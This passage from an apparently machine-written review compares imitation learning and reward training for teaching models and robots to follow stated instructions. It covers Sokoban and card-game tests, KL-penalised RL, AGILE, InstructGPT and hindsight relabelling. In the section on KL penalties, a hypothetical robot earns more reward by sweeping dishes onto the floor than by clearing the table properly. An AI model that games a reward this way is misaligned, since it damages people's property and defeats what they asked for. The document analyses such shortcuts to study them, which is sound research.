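Another problem with the card game is that the test prompts printed in the paper give the new card values in the task description but still count jacks, queens and kings as 10 in the answer template. If the prompts used in the experiment did the same, a model that used 10 was following one of two conflicting instructions. The navigation prompts have no such conflict.

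### Prompts that never changed

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 3,981 correct Sokoban moves computed by a search program. In training, the moves were always called up, down, left and right, but the test prompts renamed them with numbers, letters or a mixture of symbols.

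Success with the new names typically rose briefly and then fell to almost nothing, while success with the old names stayed high. Lin and colleagues also checked whether each answer used one of the permitted names, however good the move was. Most answers did early in training, but the share soon dropped, so the models stopped using new names that they had been able to use at first.

Their explanation is that the prompt's rules never changed during training, so the models gained nothing by reading them. This is the extreme case of the shortcut that lets robots ignore their instructions.

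Suppose the box is directly above the player and the target is directly above the box. Under the prompt's rules, 1 means up, 2 means down, 3 means left and 4 means right, so the correct answer is "1". The model answers "up" and fails. An examiner can't tell from that failure alone whether the unusual prompt confused the model about the puzzle or the model solved the puzzle and ignored the rule.

Lin and colleagues separated these possibilities with what they call fake environments. The prompt states the new rule, but the scoring still follows the old one. In the example, the possible answers would count as follows:

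| Answer | Scored by the stated rule | Scored in the fake environment |
|---|---|---|
| "1" (right move, new name) | Correct | Wrong |
| "up" (right move, old name) | Wrong | Correct |
| "2" (wrong move, new name) | Wrong | Wrong |

In the fake Sokoban environment, the Qwen model solved 93% of puzzles and the Llama model 90%, close to their results with the original prompt. When the scoring matched the stated rule, both solved none. They could still plan, but they had stopped using the part of the prompt that named the moves. Fang and colleagues' count of how often robots completed the old task is the same kind of evidence.

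### Varying the rule during training

If the words for the directions are always the same, a model can ignore the prompt's definitions of them without increasing its loss. Lin and colleagues therefore drew four random words for each Sokoban example and stated in the prompt which word meant which direction. A model that plans the right move but ignores this mapping can then do no better than guess among the four words, which adds at least ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, to its loss per move.

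They also tried imitation data with written reasoning before each answer, and trained a reward-based version of each model for comparison. The table shows the share of Sokoban puzzles solved.

| Model and training | Old names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Qwen, answers, varied rules | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 0% |
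| Qwen, reasoning | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% | 3% |
| Qwen, reasoning, varied rules | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen, reward | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 0% |
| Llama, answers only | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama, answers, varied rules | 91% | 89% | 91% | 85% | 0% |
| Llama, reasoning | 99% | 32% | 43% | 21% | 32% |
| Llama, reasoning, varied rules | 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% | 0% |
| Llama, reward | 43% | 18% | 28% | 10% | 0% |

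With varied rules, imitation on answers alone raised success with new names from zero to between 84% and 92%. Success in the fake environment fell to zero, as it should if the models had begun to use the stated names. Because the training objective stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the frozen prompt caused the collapse in Sokoban.

The result is weaker evidence that the models understood the rule. The training and test mappings given in the paper always list the names in the order up, down, left, right. A model could have learned to answer with the first name on the list whenever the correct move is up, without using the words that explain what the name means. Shuffling the list would test this, and so would a rule that "up" means down.

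For the card game, Lin and colleagues varied the value of the face cards in training, making all three worth 8 or 9, for example, or giving them the values 7, 8 and 9. They then tested values that were new to the models:

| Model and training | All worth 10 (old rule) | All worth 5 | All worth 7 | All worth 12 | Worth 11, 12, 13 | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers only | 61% | 23% | 25% | 7% | 6% | 1% |
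| Qwen, answers, varied rules | 78% | 71% | 70% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 86% | 0% |
| Qwen, reasoning, varied rules | 96% | 93% | 93% | 90% | 89% | 0% |
| Qwen, reward | 93% | 80% | 87% | 82% | 80% | 5% |
| Llama, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Llama, answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 72% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama, reasoning | 96% | 91% | 93% | 83% | 86% | 0% |
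| Llama, reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 93% | 90% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama, reward | 92% | 87% | 83% | 72% | 76% | 0% |

These results help separate misreading a rule from failing at the arithmetic. Training on varied rules made both models far better when face cards were worth 5 or 7, but left them at 10% or below when the values were 11 or more, which were larger than any in their training. The models probably used the new values and then failed at the unfamiliar arithmetic. Chu and colleagues tested only the values 11, 12 and 13, so the low card scores they report mix misreading with weak arithmetic.

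The frozen-prompt explanation doesn't fit every case. The Qwen model trained on card answers alone did poorly under new rules, but it also scored 1% in the fake environment, so it wasn't simply keeping to the old value of 10.

### What the reward-trained baselines show

Lin and colleagues conclude that imitation with the right data can match or beat reward training. In the two tables, their best imitation-trained models beat the reward-trained ones under every new rule. But those imitation-trained models had seen varied rules during training, and none of the reward-trained models in the tables had. The fairest comparison for the reward-trained models is with models trained to imitate reasoning under one fixed rule.

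Neither training method is consistently ahead on that comparison. Across the three new naming schemes in Sokoban, the Qwen model averaged 58% after imitation and 67% after reward training, even though imitation was ahead with the old names. The Llama model averaged 32% after imitation and 19% after reward training, but its reward training had already worked poorly on the familiar task, with 43% success. In the card game, both models did better after imitation under all four new rules.

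The imitation data also depended heavily on rewards. Lin and colleagues generated the reasoning examples with another model, Qwen3-8B, after training it with rewards on each task, and kept only the correct answers. The strongest imitation-trained models were therefore copying a reward-trained one. The reward-trained models began with ten steps of imitation on the same kind of reasoning. For every method, Lin and colleagues chose the saved version with the best average test results, including results under new rules, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

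Reward training preserved the ability to follow new rules in Chu and colleagues' navigation task even though its prompts never varied either, possibly because it changes a model less than imitation does. Lin and colleagues cite studies with this finding, and they tested the idea by adding a penalty to imitation that grew as the network's weights moved away from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, the Llama model's success with numbered moves in Sokoban rose from 0% to 62%, but its success with the old names fell from 92% to 77%. Staying close to the starting model seems to protect the ability to follow new rules, though the model learns the task less well. Varying the prompt protected this ability more, with almost no loss in learning the task.

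### Longer training and more examples

In the Sokoban experiments, longer imitation made rule-following worse. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the opposite with different data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning, and measured instruction following on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable conditions. After one pass through the data, the model's score was lower than before training. After eight passes, the score had risen from 64.2% to 68.9%, although none of the training data was about following such conditions.

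They also found that eight passes through 2,500 problems gave an IFEval score of 63.4%, compared with 59.8% for one pass through the full set with the same number of training steps. An experimenter who stopped early could therefore mistake temporary damage to instruction following for a lasting effect of imitation. However, sixteen passes with a constant high learning rate lowered scores on most benchmarks.

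The two results are compatible if the effect of longer training depends on the data. Sokoban answers are one word long and follow a prompt that never changes, so more repetition mostly strengthens a fixed habit. The mathematics solutions are long and varied, and Ren and colleagues argue that models copy the solutions' length and style before they learn to reason the same way. The smallest model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing even after eight passes.

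The quality of the solutions mattered more than the number of passes. The 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score fell to 52.8% when Ren and colleagues replaced the solutions with short human-written ones, some of which skipped steps. It rose to 71.7% when they kept the original solutions, which a language model had written, but removed the exploratory reasoning. A demonstration that leaves out steps the learner needs isn't useful just because a human wrote it.

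Ren and colleagues also trained the same model with rewards, using the same problems and number of updates. The imitation-trained model did better on five reasoning benchmarks. Results were mixed on the general-ability benchmarks, which include IFEval. They caution against drawing a general conclusion because the two methods used different amounts of computation and reward training depends heavily on how the reward is designed.

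Comparisons can also be unfair because reward training usually samples several answers to each question, while imitation training typically uses one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, corrected for this with Qwen2.5-7B, training on mathematics and testing on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reward training raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation training on one correct answer per problem gave a lower average.

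Hou and colleagues then trained a model by imitation on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reward training had produced, and it performed only slightly worse than the reward-trained model. When they added about 98,000 answers with wrong conclusions, to match the total number from reward training, the two models performed about equally well. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers helped because they still contained some correct steps. The larger sets also included more of the rare ways to solve a problem, and models trained on them used those methods more often in the tests.

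The best mixture of data did better than reward training, but 90% of its answers came from the reward-trained model, so it required reward training first. With a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture only tied with reward training, at 42.6 against 42.5. These results count against the broad claim that imitation merely memorises, but because Hou and colleagues didn't change any stated rules, they don't show how well either kind of model would follow a new instruction.

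### Requests with many good answers

Imitation can teach a model to apply a new rule stated in its prompt if the rule varied during training. The collapse in performance depends heavily on the training data, although Chu and colleagues attributed it to SFT itself. It is still unclear whether reward training better preserves this ability when the training rule is fixed, since the results differ between tasks and models.

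Rules such as "1 means up" are also complete, and a program can check the answer. Someone who asks for a tactful reply to a complaint hasn't defined "tactful", and many replies would be acceptable. Varying the rules in Sokoban teaches a model to look them up, but it gives no practice in working out what a speaker left out. Lin and colleagues limit their conclusion to decision-making tasks and leave open-ended writing for further study.

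Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, compared the two signals on ordinary requests, using the same recorded answers for both. In RLSR, the model writes eight answers of its own to each request, and the reward measures how close each one is in meaning to the recorded answer:

r = E(y) · E(y*) / (‖E(y)‖ ‖E(y*)‖)

y is the model's answer and y* is the recorded one. E is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A good paraphrase can earn nearly the full reward, whereas cloning would treat every changed word as an error.

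Wang and colleagues trained three models on 100,000 examples from each of two datasets, TULU and INFINITY. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge, itself a language model, prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, with a correction for length. These are the results with the smaller of two embedding networks:

| Model and data | AlpacaEval, SFT | AlpacaEval, RLSR | IFEval, SFT | IFEval, RLSR |
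|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, TULU | 4.1% | 8.6% | 58.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama-8B, INFINITY | 14.9% | 11.2% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| Qwen-7B, TULU | 8.3% | 16.4% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen-7B, INFINITY | 21.0% | 26.3% | 50.4% | 55.5% |
| Qwen-32B, TULU | 14.1% | 19.1% | 68.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen-32B, INFINITY | 37.1% | 35.9% | 64.3% | 67.2% |

RLSR won four of the six comparisons on AlpacaEval. With the larger embedding network it won five, and Qwen-7B's score on INFINITY reached 30.4%. Both methods used the same demonstrations, so a model can evidently learn something from them through a reward that it misses by copying word by word. But RLSR also used more computation, and Wang and colleagues used different software and learning rates for the two methods, so the training signal may not explain the whole difference.

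On IFEval the order was mostly reversed, with SFT ahead in four of six cases and far ahead for Llama-8B. This is probably because an answer that breaks a word limit or omits a required heading can still be close in meaning to one that complies, so it loses little reward. Verifiers that check only form have the opposite weakness, since they can miss errors in meaning. For Llama-8B, RLSR on TULU left the IFEval score near the untrained model's 18.0%. When Wang and colleagues ran SFT and then RLSR, the score reached 62.7%, higher than with SFT alone, and the AlpacaEval score rose to 10.8%.

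## Training that combines demonstrations and reward

Developers who combine demonstrations and reward usually train on the demonstrations first, and these determine what the agent is likely to try. DeepMind (2022), describing its playroom agents, called this starting behaviour a prior. Whether the agent still does what speakers mean after reward training depends on what the reward measures and how much it changes the agent's behaviour.

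### How far a reward can move the agent

Developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the imitation-trained model, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries. For a request x, training then adjusts the policy π to

maximise J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β E[ log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ], averaged over the policy's own answers y.

Here r is the reward, π_ref is the imitation-trained model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a robot, y is everything it does in an episode. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

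To find the best policy, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Putting this into J cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β E[ log (π(y | x) / π*(y | x)) ]

The first term is the same for every policy. The average in the second is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent that acts over many steps.

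Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the imitation-trained model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If the demonstrators understood their requests and the model learned this from them, that understanding is part of the prior. Korbak et al. also point out that without the penalty, the best policy would give all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, even if many others were nearly as good.

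Suppose someone tells a robot to "clear the table". The imitation-trained model puts the dishes away with probability 0.9 and sweeps them to the floor with probability 0.1. The reward depends mostly on how quickly the table is empty, so putting the dishes away earns 0.6 and sweeping them off earns 1.0. Under the best policy, the odds of sweeping are

π*(sweep) / π*(put away) = (0.1 / 0.9) × exp(0.4 / β)

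At β = 0.5, the robot sweeps the dishes to the floor about 20% of the time, and at β = 0.1, about 86%. The two actions are equally likely when 0.4/β = ln 9, or β ≈ 0.18. The penalty keeps the robot more likely to follow the demonstrators' interpretation only when β is above that value.

But the same penalty also protects bad habits. Suppose another robot learned from skewed recordings and lifts the mug 99% of the time when asked for the bowl. This time the reward is right, with 1 for the bowl and 0 for the mug:

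| β | Sweeps the dishes to the floor | Lifts the bowl when asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 99.6% |

No setting in the table makes both robots reliable. The formula treats all behaviour the imitation-trained model favours the same way, whether it came from understanding the request or from ignoring it. A better reward would remove the conflict. If sweeping earned only 0.5 because it breaks things, a weaker penalty would make the robot more likely to put the dishes away.

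### Penalties in practice

The formula describes where training would end if it ran until nothing improved, but developers usually stop earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. It cites a finding that, at the same distance, the penalty raised the score from the learned reward but not the quality that the reward was meant to measure. PPO also limits each update, which restrains the policy somewhat even without the penalty.

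In robotics, a penalty can serve mainly to speed up learning. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* tests this with OpenVLA in Liu and colleagues' pick-and-place setting. The researchers trained a reference model on 2,000 demonstrations and tried three ways of using it or its data in reward training. They started PPO from the reference model, penalised divergence from it, or kept cloning the demonstrations alongside PPO. In the last two versions, the extra term had its full weight for 100,000 steps and then faded to nothing by 300,000. The table gives success rates under familiar conditions and in three groups of unfamiliar ones:

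| Training | Practice steps | Familiar | Language | Vision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 82% | 60% | 74% | 46% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 62% | 65% | 67% |
| PPO from the reference model | 1 million | 87% | 69% | 78% | 51% |
| PPO with cloning | 1 million | 91% | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| PPO with the penalty | 1 million | 93% | 76% | 76% | 79% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 75% | 76% | 82% |

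With the penalty, the robot needed about half as much practice to reach the same level. Just starting from the reference model helped less, especially in the action tests, where success stayed close to that of imitation alone. The researchers suggest that a policy already closely fitted to the demonstrations is harder for PPO to change.

These are measures of success only. The language column is one average over several tests, and the study doesn't report which object the robot reached for when it failed. Nor did the researchers test whether the final policy kept anything the demonstrators understood. Once the penalty had faded, nothing in the objective favoured it, much as if β had fallen to zero in the table-clearing example. (The penalty also used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so the formula for π* wouldn't apply exactly.)

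The results are also noisy. Under familiar conditions, the robot succeeded 68% of the time with a weak penalty and 75% with no penalty. The weak penalty may have done some harm, but chance is at least as likely an explanation because most settings had only one or two training runs.

### A reward learned from finished examples

It would be hard to write a program that recognises a properly cleared table, but a network might learn to recognise one from examples. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) tried this approach in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, using a method called AGILE. Their agent moved coloured blocks around a five-by-five grid. Each example paired an instruction with a picture of a finished arrangement, but did not show the actions that produced it.

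A reward network learned to distinguish these pairs from the states the agent reached when given instructions. The agent received a reward of 1 at each step where the network put the probability that its current state fulfilled the instruction above 50%. As the agent improves, more of the states used as wrong examples are actually right. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discarded the 75% of the agent's states that the network rated most likely to be successes, and used only the rest as wrong examples.

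The main test used 990 possible instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The agent succeeded 99.5% of the time. An agent trained with a correct, hand-written reward, plus an extra task of predicting that reward, reached 99.9%. When the researchers left a tenth of the instructions out of training, the agent did as well on those as on the rest.

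This is good evidence that the agent used its instructions, although the study reports only success rates. The blocks started in random places, and the same blocks could usually serve several requests, so an agent couldn't reach 99.5% success by looking at the scene alone. But the instructions were formulas from a small artificial grammar, and those left out of training only recombined familiar terms. With 8,000 examples, the agent succeeded only about 60% of the time, and the best results took more than 100,000.

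AGILE also separates learning what an instruction asks for from learning how to carry it out. When Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares impossible to move, the agent's success rate on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98% to 52%. They then trained the agent further with the old reward network, without updating that network, and the success rate rose to 69.3%. The reward network could still identify correct results, which helped the agent find new ways to reach them.

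In a harder task, the agent had to make shapes such as a circle or a snake, which could appear anywhere on the grid and in many orientations. Human judges found that it succeeded in 58% of 200 episodes. It succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks, but only 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way. It often started on the right shape and then got stuck, so many of these failures were probably due to a lack of skill.

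A reward like this could correct the robot that sweeps dishes to the floor, because the examples would show dishes in the cupboard. But it couldn't teach the robot to carry a full mug level, because the examples would show only the finished state. The examples in this study came from a program, so AGILE recovered the meaning that the program assigned to each instruction. There is also no cloned agent to compare AGILE with, because the examples contain no actions to clone.

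### Human judgments of the agent's own attempts

The reward network for DeepMind's playroom agents learned from raters' marks to compute a utility U, which should rise after progress and fall after a mistake. The reward at each step is the change in utility:

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

Here xₜ is everything the agent has seen and heard up to time t. If the request is to put the orange duck on a shelf, picking up the duck should raise U, and picking up another object should lower it. To make the network use the request, the team also trained it on deliberately wrong examples. In a third of the training episodes, they swapped in a request or a spoken reply from another episode.

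*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an agent that started from a cloned policy and kept imitating human recordings throughout its reward training. It practised on requests replayed from earlier sessions. People who gave the finished agent live requests judged 89% of the interactions successful, which is 93% of the rate for human solvers. The imitation-trained MIA reached over 70%, but in a separate evaluation by DeepMind (2021), so the difference only roughly indicates how much the feedback added.

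Comparisons within the later study suggest the same conclusion. On requests to put one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding the reward roughly doubled its success rate. The agent trained with the reward also did better than a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters.

The study measured success, but success in the playroom depends heavily on the request. The failures of the earlier agent, which had no access to the request, showed this. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from understanding requests better. The new agent also finished tasks faster and improved more on physical tasks than on answering questions, which suggests that much of the gain was in skill.

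The source of the reward mattered too. The team trained another version with hand-written rewards for six simple kinds of task, such as lifting and counting. It did well on those tasks but poorly on requests that people had made up. Both versions combined imitation with reward, but the reward also had to cover the range of things people ask for.

Replaying recorded requests limits how well an agent can learn to handle unclear ones. Raters were told to count it as progress when the agent asked a relevant question, such as which of two balls to move. But the person in a recording can't answer a new question, so the agent couldn't practise asking one and using the answer.

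In the same year, Ouyang and colleagues used human judgments to train InstructGPT, the language model that made this approach widely known. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers for SFT and ranked the models' answers from best to worst. A reward network learned from pairs in these rankings by minimising

−log σ( r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) )

where σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. PPO then trained the fine-tuned model to raise this reward, with a penalty of the kind described above for moving away from the SFT model.

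The contractors usually hadn't written the prompts themselves, so they had to work out what the writer wanted, both when they wrote answers and when they compared them. The demonstrations and the reward therefore both depended on the contractors' interpretation of the prompts. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of an SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time. The reward stage therefore added something people valued, though a preference can reflect many things besides following instructions. Raters also checked whether answers met explicit conditions, such as a two-paragraph limit. Models trained with human feedback met such conditions more often than the original GPT-3 and attempted the wrong task less often. Since GPT-3 had neither kind of extra training, this improvement reflects the combined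 effect of demonstrations and reward.

### Teaching the reward to notice a mismatch

The playroom team used wrong requests to improve a reward that came mainly from human ratings. In CounterAlign (August 2026), Kondoh and colleagues used mismatched instructions and movements without any ratings.

For the mismatches, Kondoh and colleagues chose instructions of intermediate similarity, because a mismatch between very different instructions is too easy to spot, while the same movement may suit two very similar ones. They also made examples by replacing both the instruction and the movement. Some of these pairs would be correct by accident, so the researchers treated the pairs as unlabelled instead of wrong.

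CounterAlign's gains on changed tasks were uneven across the four LIBERO suites:

| Suite | Cloning | Offline reinforcement learning, no mismatched pairs | With mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 55% | 60% | 63% |
| Object | 10% | 22% | 26% |
| Goal | 17% | 29% | 46% |
| Long | 17% | 14% | 29% |

The mismatched pairs helped most on Goal and Long. Goal's tasks share a scene, so an instruction from another Goal recording is often one the robot could have received. That may make the mismatch more informative, but it doesn't explain the gain on Long.

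This study changed the task, so it tested whether the robot used the new instruction and measured more than success on familiar requests. But it counted only completed tasks, so a failure could mean that the robot misread the instruction or that it lacked the skill. The tests on a real robot moved the objects but kept the same requests, so the rise in average success over four tasks, from 48% to 63%, is little evidence of how well the robot reads instructions.

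### Giving failed attempts the right instruction

A robot that puts the tape in a bowl when asked for the green container has failed, but it has also produced a good example of "put the tape in the bowl". In July 2026, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, used such failures in reward training. Their method works in four steps:

1. The robot makes several attempts at the same instruction, and each earns 1 for success or 0 for failure.
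2. If the average is below 0.8, a vision-and-language model watches one of the failures and writes an instruction that fits what the robot did. It can also answer that the robot did nothing useful.
3. The model scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, with 0.5 for unclear cases.
4. GRPO trains the policy on both the original instruction and the new one.

This lets GRPO learn even from groups in which every attempt failed. On LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks, ordinary GRPO could use only 20–40% of its groups, while the hindsight method used 70–80%. The hindsight method reached GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the practice.

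Xu and colleagues also tried the hindsight method on a real robot arm. The task, putting the green container in the bowl, was not in the robot's demonstrations. At first the robot never succeeded, and it often grasped the tape regardless of the instruction. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with the hindsight method and 22% with GRPO alone.

The main results measure success on the tasks the robot practised. A robot that learned to move the green container whatever it was told would also score well on the final test, because that was the only task in the test. Some smaller experiments come closer to measuring whether the robot follows the instruction. In simulation, a robot told to "close the microwave" at first went for a mug instead. After training, it no longer did this, and its success rate rose from 0% to 94%.

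Xu and colleagues then repeated the training with the same movements and rewards, but shuffled the new instructions so that they no longer matched the attempts. Success on the microwave task was 0%, so the robot needed instructions that matched its movements and couldn't learn the task from the extra rewards alone. In another test, robots trained on one LIBERO-PRO suite had to follow eight instructions from a different suite, with unfamiliar tasks and scenes. The hindsight method did better than GRPO on five instructions, worse on one and the same on two.

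Xu and colleagues also tested imitation by adapting an older method that copies the relabelled attempts instead of using them for reward training. After 20 training steps on the Goal suite, the imitation method succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for the hindsight method. This is evidence against copying relabelled failures, but not against imitating good demonstrations. The older method was designed for language models, and a version built for robots might do better.

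The relabelling also depends on the original reward to identify failures. If that reward were given whenever the table was empty, sweeping the dishes to the floor would count as a success, so the vision-and-language model would never relabel it.
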